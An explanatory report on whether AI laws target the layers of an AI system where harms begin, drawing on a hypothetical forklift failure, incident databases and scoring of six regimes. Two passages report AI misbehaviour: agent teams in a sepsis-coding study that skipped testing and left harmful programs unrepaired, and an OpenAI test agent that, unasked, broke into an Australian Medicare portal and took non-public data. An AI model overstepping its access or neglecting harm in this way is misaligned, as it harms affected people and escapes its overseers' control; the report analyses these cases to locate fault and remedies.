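# Whether AI regulation targets the layers where harms actually arise

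## What are the layers of an AI system, and what does it mean for harm to arise at one?

AI regulation is the law that governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The broadest AI law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and whose duties take effect in stages. Older laws also apply to AI, because it is now built into products that governments regulated long before AI existed. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation covers factory robots and forklift trucks. Cars go through type approval, in which a public authority certifies a design before the manufacturer may sell cars built to it.

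Each of these laws must assign duties to someone, and an AI product often passes through several companies before it reaches the people it affects. One company runs the data centre, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth builds it into a machine. Critics often say that lawmakers have concentrated on the text and images produced at the end of this chain and neglected the models, the later changes to them, the machines they control and the computing power they need. Whether the critics are right depends on how one divides an AI system into layers and what it means for harm to arise at one of them.

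### Six layers

Writers on AI disagree about how to divide a system into layers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the conventional three: compute, data and models. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) adopts five from Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses eight and arranges them in a loop, since the consequences of an AI system's action become data for the next action. A legal duty achieves little if it falls on someone who cannot carry it out, so a layer here means a part of an AI system's production or operation that a distinct party can control. Six parts fit this definition.

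Infrastructure is the data centres, chips, networks and power supply that AI runs on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the same name for roughly the same category. Cloud companies control most of the infrastructure that others rent, such as a cluster of processors that a start-up hires for a month to train a model.

Training on that infrastructure produces the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The developer that trained the model controls the weights at first and decides who else may have them. It can keep them on its own servers and sell access, give them to approved users, or publish them for anyone to download, as developers of open-weight language models do. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* treats that choice as an act of governance in itself, and a developer cannot reverse it after publishing the weights.

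Modification covers later changes to the weights, usually through fine-tuning. This is further training on new data, typically with a tiny fraction of the original computing power. A software firm that fine-tunes a general language model on radiology reports is a modifier. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* groups fine-tuned models with the originals, which makes sense for tracing who supplies what. But the two should be separated when assigning duties, because the firm that changes a model may have had no contact with the firm that made it.

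The system layer is everything around the model, including sensors, instructions, databases, and the thresholds at which a result triggers an action. Several parties can share control of it. In a typical chatbot, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), the model's provider sets rules that developers and users cannot override, the application's developer adds instructions within those rules, and the user types a request. None of them sees all the constraints the others have set.

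An output is what the system produces for a given input, such as a credit score, a paragraph or a recommendation. The company running the system can filter, label or withhold it. Actuation is the step at which an output changes something, by moving a machine or executing an operation in software. The people who control this step are those who connect the model to, say, a brake or a bank account, and those who then operate the equipment. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools. Darapaneni and colleagues use lending to illustrate the difference between output and actuation, noting that a model that scores an applicant carries different legal and practical risks from an agent that rejects the applicant and records the refusal.

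### A forklift that does not brake

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that involves all six layers. A warehouse driver operates a forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the brake doesn't engage. The driver stops the truck by hand, metres short of the colleague. Afterwards, there is no record that would let anyone tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault. Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, use the case to criticise the EU's 2026 decision to take machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules.

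The technology in this invented story is ordinary. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on an autonomous forklift for construction sites, describes how a working machine does this. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points. Software groups the points into objects, tracks each one, and compares its predicted movement with the truck's path, speed and braking distance. If the two conflict, the truck makes an emergency stop and stands still until an operator restarts it. Commercial products can do less. A camera system from the truck brand Yale slows the vehicle gradually when it detects a pedestrian, while the operator "remains in ultimate control", according to Forkliftaction's *Yale launches new pedestrian awareness system*.

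A stack of boxes is also a realistic cause of failure because it can block part of the view. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) identifies this problem, called occlusion, as the dominant failure condition for pedestrian detection in cluttered places. *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) also reports missed detections from occlusion, and further errors from shadow, glare and distance, though its cameras were used to detect pallets rather than people.

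Ståhl and Romani do not say who built their forklift, so the supply chain described here is hypothetical. A vision company rents cloud processors (infrastructure) to train a general person-detector (weights). A brake supplier fine-tunes the detector on warehouse footage, nearly all of which shows people in full view (modification). The truck maker adds the camera, the tracking software and a score threshold below which detections are ignored (system). The detector gives the half-hidden colleague a score below the threshold, and the system reports a clear path (output). The brake controller receives no command, so it does not apply the brakes (actuation).

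### Three meanings of "where harm arises"

Someone who asks where the harm arose may want to know where the fault entered. In this supply chain it entered at modification, because the brake supplier trained on too few half-hidden people. A small change in the facts would change the answer. If the detector had given the colleague a reasonably high score, but the truck maker had set too high a threshold in order to avoid nuisance stops, the fault would lie in the system layer, with the truck maker rather than the brake supplier.

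The question of where harm arises can also mean where a fault turns into injury. For a forklift, this is always at actuation, because a wrong score on a processor can injure someone only if the truck keeps rolling. In Ståhl and Romani's story, the fault never causes an injury because the driver uses the brake pedal.

The question may instead be where prevention costs least, which depends heavily on engineering detail. *Occlusion for Free* found that a check in the system layer helped a low-cost robot deal with half-hidden people, while three versions of the more obvious remedy, retraining the detector, did not improve detection outside the conditions of its training data. Those versions added depth estimates to the image, hid parts of objects during training, or steered the model towards visible parts. The check compares two estimates of a person's distance from a single camera, both of which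 the robot already computes. They err in opposite directions when something blocks the view, so a gap between them reveals the obstruction, and the robot can then plan more cautiously. But the check only works once a person has been detected, so it would not help someone the forklift's detector missed altogether. For that person the cheapest protection may be a second sensor on the truck, or a change that involves no AI, such as moving the boxes back from the aisle.

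So the fault can occur at modification and the injury at actuation, while the cheapest remedy is in the system layer or on the warehouse floor. Darapaneni and colleagues write that the layer where harm appears is usually not the one where the control belongs. They support this with a handful of documented incidents, mostly privacy and security failures, picked to illustrate the point, and with some hypothetical chains of events. This evidence makes the pattern plausible but doesn't establish how common it is.

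The party with the cheapest remedy may also be unaware that anyone needs it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know how their models can fail but not how customers will use them, while users know their own circumstances but may not know how the models can fail. In the example, the brake supplier knows what the footage contained and the warehouse manager knows where the boxes stand.

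### Splitting expected harm into parts

A piece of arithmetic makes the difference between these meanings easier to handle. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from an automated decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the severity of the harm, and A is the level of automation, from 0 where a human decides to 1 where the system acts unchecked. The first term is the probability of failure, the second is the probability that a failure causes harm at that level of automation, and the third is the average severity of harm when it occurs. If there is no loss without harm, expected loss equals the probability of harm times its average severity. If harm comes only through failure, the probability of harm equals P(F) × P(H | F, A). The AI Act defines risk more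 coarsely, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which merges the first two terms. Keeping them separate matters here because different layers govern them.

In an invented example, the AI has a 0.02 probability of missing each person who steps into the forklift's path. The driver usually brakes in time, so a miss leads to an injury with probability 0.10. An injury costs €100,000 on average. The expected loss per encounter is 0.02 × 0.10 × €100,000, or €200. The table shows how various improvements would change this loss.

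| Invented example | P(failure) | P(injury given failure) | Average severity | Expected loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift as built | 0.02 | 0.10 | €100,000 | €200 |
| Better model | 0.01 | 0.10 | €100,000 | €100 |
| Independent brake | 0.02 | 0.02 | €100,000 | €40 |
| Better model and independent brake | 0.01 | 0.02 | €100,000 | €20 |
| Second brake that shares the blind spot | 0.02 | 0.08 | €100,000 | €160 |

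A better model halves the first term. An independent brake doesn't change the model but cuts the second term, here by stopping four in five of the collisions that both the AI and the driver would have let through. The last row shows how much this benefit depends on the brake being independent. A lidar of the kind in *ADAPT* reacts to any object in the truck's path, whether or not software can tell that it is a person, so it removes recognition errors. But it cannot detect a person behind boxes. If most misses happen because boxes block every sensor on the truck, the second brake stops only one in five of those collisions, and improving the model becomes the better choice. Cost also matters, because every truck needs its own second brake, whereas one round of retraining can improve every truck that runs the model.

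The formula's assumptions also fail in some cases. A colleague who steps out one metre ahead of a moving truck may be hit even if the AI works perfectly, so harm can occur without any failure. The terms can also affect each other. A driver who has learned to trust a good automatic brake may watch the aisle less closely, in which case lowering the first term raises the second. Srivastava and Sah similarly allow for the possibility that the level of automation affects how carefully a company tests.

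Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update revived dormant code. They calculate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing before release to about $45 million. Both figures rest on assumed probabilities, and the 98% chance of failure behind the $74 million figure comes from treating one actual loss as an average. Testing also reduces the loss more than oversight does, which is awkward for the paper's argument that companies spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. Srivastava and Sah leave measurement to later work, so the formula is best read as a way to keep the terms distinct.

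They suggest that the failure term is mainly the developer's responsibility and the propagation term mainly the deployer's. The forklift case doesn't fit this division neatly, because the one who can install a second brake is the truck maker, who neither trained the model nor runs the warehouse.

### The legal tools

The AI Act assigns most of its duties to providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many distinct tasks), or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Whoever sells the forklift's braking system under its own brand is the provider, and the warehouse company is the deployer. Usage varies outside the Act. Reed and colleagues,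 for instance, reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model.

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. Sometimes a notified body, an officially recognised independent organisation, has to take part. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the annexes to the Machinery Regulation, which include examination of a sample design, approval of the manufacturer's whole quality system, and checks on a single unit.

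The lightest route is "internal production control", which ProductIP, a compliance service, describes as self-certification. The manufacturer checks its own product, compiles the technical file and declares that the product conforms, with no notified body involved. This is quick and cheap, but it leaves the judgement to the manufacturer, which has the most to gain from a favourable result but also knows the product best.

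Under type approval, a public authority, rather than the manufacturer, examines and certifies a type of vehicle, or a system such as its brakes, before sale. The manufacturer may then sell vehicles that match the approved type. Reed and colleagues find that regulation of AI that controls physical processes tends to work in a similar way, with testing and certification before use. They cite Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for something close to a driving test for the vehicle.

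Legislation usually states a requirement in general terms, and European standards organisations, at the Commission's request, write harmonised standards that specify how to meet it. A manufacturer who follows them has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, carries this presumption from one law to the other by letting manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards for high-risk AI in a machine until machinery has AI standards of its own. Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot supply one that the legislation lacks.

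Liability makes someone pay for an injury after it happens. It is also meant to prevent injuries, since a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a rule from the economics of accident law that places liability on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties could each reduce the harm, any that is not exposed to liability will invest too little in doing so. Courts do not simply apply that rule. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions people took against it. A claimant must also be able to show what went wrong. If the forklift had struck the colleague, the missing record would have made it hard to determine whether the brake supplier, the truck maker or the employer was responsible, and a court cannot obtain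 a log that the maker never designed the machine to keep.

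## At which layers do recorded AI harms begin?

The main public evidence on AI failures comes from a few incident databases, which draw mostly on news reports. These databases are a fair guide to the kinds of harm that journalists notice, but they don't reliably show the layer at which each harm began. Experiments and detailed case studies provide some of this missing information.

### What the databases count

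The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports from the public, and its editors review them and group them by event. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) figures quoted in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that clusters news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both with a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository. After merging duplicates and dropping OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, it had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

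Such totals depend heavily on what counts as one incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged an American user's self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

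*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the AIID includes near misses, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. A forklift that stops metres short of a worker would therefore be an incident for the AIID but not for the OECD. Near misses help trace causes because they reveal faults that a later safeguard caught. Mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

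### Why entries seldom name a layer

Most coding schemes sort incidents by the resulting harm. MIT's AI Risk Repository, which compiles 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, has one such scheme, with seven domains divided into 24 narrower types such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether they intended the outcome, and whether the event came before or after deployment. MIT uses both schemes to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID).

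Even the causal scheme is too coarse to identify the layer where a harm began. If the forklift had hit the worker, a coder would probably enter "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment". The entry would be the same whether the brake supplier had trained the detector on poor footage or the truck maker had set the threshold too high.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, one of several that the AIID hosts, comes closer. Coders use it to record what a system was for, which technique it used and what went wrong technically, and they mark each label as known or potential. Possible causes include too little training data and concept drift, in which the world changes after training. These labels could distinguish bad footage from a bad threshold only if the coder knew which was at fault. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), coders judge technical causes from public information,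 and the AIID's field for life-cycle stage offers only development or deployment. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a separate field for causes.

A new field would not help much without better sources. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AIID and AIAAIC as relying mainly on news and trade media. Journalists can usually find out who was harmed, but they may not learn how a company trained its model. The companies that know more rarely disclose it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33.

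Mengesha and colleagues write that databases built on news coverage also contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic or diffuse ones. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents from November 2024 that show the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The lost traffic shows up only in the outlets' own statistics, while anyone can quote the chatbot's reply.

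Harmful content is easy to report because people can see it. The sexualised images behind the scandal over the chatbot Grok were themselves the evidence. Reporting is biased towards all visible harms, including driverless-car crashes, while causes further back remain obscure. A deepfake looks much the same in a news story whether its maker used a general image model or an adapter, a small file of extra weights, trained for the purpose.

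A rise in recorded incidents is equally hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues found two matches in the AIID for their self-harm question in 2024 and twelve in 2025. They then estimated the actual numbers from surveys, user counts and data published by OpenAI. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which Americans sought support over self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the paper's uncertainty model gives this reading a probability of only 59%. Still, the sixfold increase in entries is compatible with chatbots having become safer per conversation.

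### Causes along the life cycle and between companies

Researchers who start from how systems are built, rather than from news reports, have better described the possible causes of harm. Harini Suresh and John Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021) distinguishes seven points at which harm can enter. The table applies them to the forklift, with invented details.

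| Source of harm | How it might arise in the forklift | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias: accurate data reflects a harmful state of the world | Drivers have long passed close to colleagues, so the AI learns that close passes are normal | Weights or modification |
| Representation bias: the data underrepresents some cases | Nearly all the footage shows people in full view | Modification |
| Measurement bias: the label is a poor proxy | The supplier labels a moment dangerous only if the driver braked | Modification |
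| Aggregation bias: one model serves groups that differ | One detector serves both bright warehouses and dim cold stores | Weights or modification |
| Learning bias: a training choice worsens results for some cases | Training rewards average accuracy, at the expense of rare poses | Weights or modification |
| Evaluation bias: the test data is unrepresentative | The test images also show people in full view | Modification |
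| Deployment bias: people use the system for something it does not suit | A truck designed for closed aisles works in a busy loading bay | Actuation |

Six of these seven faults enter before the truck reaches a warehouse, but a coder working from a news report of the collision would record all of them as arising after deployment. Suresh and Guttag's framework offers a way to look for causes but does not show how often each one occurs. It also suits models that learn from a fixed dataset better than agents that act through software tools.

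It also works best when the fault has a single location. *Locating Fault for AI Harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) applies systems theory, an approach from safety engineering, to AI supply chains. In this approach, an accident can happen because of how parts interact, even when each part works as its maker intended. Suppose the brake supplier gives uncertain detections low scores, assuming the truck maker will set a low threshold. The truck maker sets a high one, assuming any real person will score well. Either choice could be reasonable, but together they mean the truck fails to detect people who are half hidden.

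Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that it makes sense to hold a party responsible for a harm only if that party both knows about the risk and has control over it. They add that commercial confidentiality can prevent parties further down the supply chain from learning about risks, and that some risks appear only when a customer uses the combined product.

When layers interact, their shares of the harm can also add up to more than 100%. If 100 collisions each required both the low score and the high threshold, better scores would have prevented all 100, and so would a lower threshold. Each layer's share would then be 100%, for a total of 200%. This overlap would not appear in a database that allows only one cause per incident, because the coder would have to choose between the layers.

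The systems view also has a drawback, because if the whole chain is responsible for every accident, each company can leave the risk for another to deal with. Researchers have observed similar behavior among AI agents.

### Safety lost above the model

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides from hospital records whether to treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the single-agent version, one agent wrote the whole program. In the team version, a manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another. The researchers ran each version about 30 times per model, on five models from the AI company Anthropic.

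The instructions told the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 costs an average of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would give up.

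The teams sacrificed safety more often than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

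Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix it when they found that it would harm patients. The single agent's advantage, averaged over the models, fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a repair.

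That analysis is only suggestive, because it shows a correlation between behaviour and results. The AI model that labelled the behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model. The teams' sepsis programs were also cheaper to run, as the instructions had asked, so "less safe" here means a different trade-off rather than a malfunction.

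The comparison isolates the effect of the system layer, because the weights were identical in both arrangements and only the system around them changed. A safety test of the model alone would have missed a gap of up to 59 points. The most reliable remedy also changed the system, by giving one agent authority to fix any part of the program and having the manager write a safety specification. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. All five models come from one developer and the tasks were built around a conflict, so the study shows that safety can be lost at this layer but not how often that happens in practice.

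### An agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) says it was looking for figures on Australian spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The Australian government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

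Several layers contributed to the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent that lacked the safeguards typical of public models. These safeguards can be in the weights, if the developer trains a model to refuse, or in the system, if separate software blocks certain actions. The system layer also failed because OpenAI's test setup let the agent reach live government websites and nobody noticed the intrusion for 54 days. The harm occurred at actuation, when the agent retrieved non-public data and wrote a file to the server. The breach also required a security flaw outside the AI, in the portal. Only the Australian agency that runs the portal could repair it.

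An output filter would have done little, because the request was innocent and a table of medicine spending is harmless. Duties that begin at a product's release would have come too late, because the intrusion happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The AIID's label for life-cycle stage, usually uninformative, would be informative here, since the incident belongs under development.

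The agent's route also helps show where prevention would have taken the least effort. It had first tried to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but good defences stopped it and it went on to the next site. Restricting what the agent could reach during the test would have protected every website at once, and only OpenAI could have done that. Repairing the portal would have protected just one website, though against human intruders as well.

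Slow reporting then prolonged the risk. OpenAI found the intrusion in August, during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, and waited about another month before emailing the Australian agency. According to Information Age, nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. For nearly three months, the agency did not know about a weakness that someone else might have found.

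### Old weaknesses and cheaper attacks

The Medicare agent had no malicious user behind it, unlike the attacks that worried Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the autumn of 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Horne attributed the danger to vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that AI now makes easier to find. Large software suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials said then that they had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

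The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Victims take time to discover and report intrusions, which may explain why the rise became apparent only in late November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, relays the agency's explanation that attackers have combined software designed for authorised security tests with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones, to exploit weaknesses that were already known.

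These attacks would fall under one type of harm in a database, although they involve different layers. An attacker with an open model has the weights, and the developer can't take them back. An attacker with resold access depends on a model running on the developer's servers, so the developer can close the account if it detects the abuse. In both cases the testing software belongs to the system layer and the damage occurs at actuation, on the victim's computers. The victim can often prevent the damage by fixing known flaws, which requires no control over AI.

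It is also unclear how much of this harm AI causes. According to the NCSC, AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but does not give attackers new capabilities. Suppose a country would have suffered 100 intrusions without AI but suffers 150 with it, and attackers used AI in all 150. AI would then be responsible for only 50 of them, a third of the total. The NCSC describes a "marked rise" but does not estimate how many intrusions would have happened without AI. Public databases are little help because attackers do not reveal themselves and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not say whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more harmful relative to the number attempted.

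### What the counts can support

Allmendinger and colleagues come closest to counting harms by layer. They coded whether each harm arose in the AI system's capabilities, in its interaction with people or in its wider effects on society. Of 1,894 incidents for which they give this split, 1,107 (58%) arose in capabilities, 472 (25%) in interaction and 315 (17%) in wider effects. The capabilities category covers the weights, any modification and much of the surrounding system, so it cannot be used to tell whether the original developer, a modifier or the builder of the product introduced the fault.

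The 58% is also probably too high for AI incidents in general. The sample contains only incidents involving companies that file with the US securities regulator, and five of those companies account for 76% of it. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but 8% of the sample, while failures and limitations of AI systems make up 13% of all incidents and 30% of the sample. For nearly half of the misuse incidents in the full collection (1,706 of 3,828), the records name no company that provided or deployed the AI, so nobody can trace those incidents to a layer from the database alone.

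A larger sample would not cure the underlying problem. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three quantities, which in simplified form multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × proportion recorded

If the proportion of harms that gets reported differs between layers, each layer's recorded share will be wrong however many incidents the database contains. Suppose outputs and modifications each cause 1,000 harms in a year, and news reports capture 10% of the output harms and 1% of the modification harms. The database would contain 100 output harms and 10 modification harms, so outputs would seem to cause 91% of the total instead of half. Nobody has measured these proportions. Trends are more reliable than shares, because a bias that stays constant cancels out in a comparison between two years.

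The records can show that a kind of harm happens, and sometimes set a minimum for how often. The Medicare case alone refutes the idea that harm begins only after a company releases a product. But the records cannot show that most harm begins in outputs, or in weights. A critic who cites the number of deepfake stories to argue that lawmakers are right or wrong to concentrate on content is relying partly on newspapers' choices about what to cover.

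Better evidence would have to come from the companies, which hold the logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models committed signatories to give authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause. Such reports could show whether an incident resulted from a bad threshold or bad footage. Under the AI Act, however, serious-incident reports go to different authorities depending on the type of AI, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of those authorities has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them.

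## Do AI laws mainly regulate outputs and content?

Some of the best-known AI laws regulate outputs, and most of these are recent. Between September 2025 and December 2026, new duties concerning AI-generated text, images or sound took effect in China, India, the United States and the EU. This makes the critics' charge plausible, but it doesn't show that outputs receive more legal attention than the layers before and after them.

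### Labelling and removal

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, places or events. The 2026 amendments gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks.

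The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties took effect. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes the guidelines as non-binding but intended to shape enforcement by national authorities (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They exempt routine spelling and grammar corrections, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, and companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

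China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require a label that people can perceive and another in the file's metadata. They apply both to services that generate content and to platforms that distribute it. Darapaneni and colleagues judge that China regulates outputs more completely than any other jurisdiction they examined. But since August 2023, China has also required companies to use lawful training data and to undergo a security assessment before they release a generative AI service to the public.

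India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Platforms that carry "synthetically generated information" now have duties to label it and take it down. Darapaneni and colleagues say the definition leaves unclear whether a structured medical report written by AI would count. They also expect courts to test the rules against India's constitutional protection of speech.

The US Take It Down Act is narrower. In May 2025, it made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't require labels or place any duty on the company that trained the image model.

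Labels mainly address deception, and they do so imperfectly. Suppose 20 of every 100 images are synthetic and law-abiding services mark 18 of them. Labelling then lowers the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic from 20 in 100 to 2 in 82. However, the two unmarked fakes probably come from people who set out to deceive, and viewers now have more reason to trust those images. Darapaneni and colleagues regard labelling as an interim measure and provenance, a verifiable record of where a recording came from, as the more durable remedy.

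### How far six regimes reach each layer

The number of laws on AI outputs doesn't show whether lawmakers neglect other layers. Darapaneni and colleagues' book contains the only published scoring of how far the law reaches into each layer. It compares the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, China's administrative rules, and US federal and state law. It also includes a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST and ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI.

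A regime scores 0 at a layer if none of its provisions reach that layer, 1 if they reach it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, 2 if a general duty covers it, and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty is aimed at it. The table gives the AI Act's scores and the average for all six regimes. "Retrieval" covers the information a system looks up while working, "memory" what it keeps between uses, and "feedback" the new data its actions produce.

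| Layer in the book | AI Act's score | Basis for that score | Mean of six regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 3 | Requirements for training data | 2.3 |
| Retrieval | 1 | Risk management and robustness, indirectly | 1.2 |
| Model | 3 | Duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | 2.3 |
| Output | 2 | Marking under Article 50 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 1 | Logs and monitoring after sale | 1.0 |
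| Agent | 0 | None | 0.3 |
| Action | 1 | Human oversight and deployers' general duties | 0.8 |
| Feedback | 2 | Monitoring after sale and incident reports | 1.7 |

The book calls the last four layers "agentic", so the AI Act's agentic mean is (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4, or 1.0. Half of the four points come from feedback, which includes the duties to monitor a system after sale and report serious incidents. The mean of the other three layers is 0.67. The agent layer scores 0 because the Act has no provision on how one system may delegate authority to another.

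By these figures, the law covers models more than outputs, so the critics are wrong about models. But they are right about action, because the two layers where a system decides what to do and then does it have the lowest scores.

Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the gap with MedScan AI, a hypothetical system that reads chest X-rays and drafts referrals. It also orders follow-up tests by itself at an Indian health centre with no doctor on duty. In one scenario, a patient's file says that the patient declines further testing, but the system books a test anyway. Complying with every law that applies to the system, or labelling the referral letter, would not have prevented the booking or left a record of why it happened.

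### How much depends on the scorers

The authors scored the laws based on their own readings, and they invite readers who disagree to change a score and recalculate. Several scores are open to challenge. NIST's framework gets 3 for both model and output, although it is voluntary and the scale gives voluntary guidance only 1. India gets 0 for output, even though the same chapter lists its February 2026 rules on labelling and takedown. The United States gets 1 for output based on a ruling on robocalls and state deepfake laws, with no mention of the Take It Down Act. Both the Indian and American rules seem to meet the book's definition of a 3.

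| Version of the scores | Model | Output | Action | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| India and US raised to 3 for output | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Both voluntary frameworks left out | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Both changes | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Correcting two cells puts the output layer ahead of the model layer, so the published order of those two layers is unreliable. The corrected order isn't much more reliable, because the scale gives a precise duty a high score however little it covers. For example, the Take It Down Act applies only to intimate images but would score as high as China's rules for all synthetic media. The low scores for action and agents hardly change in any version.

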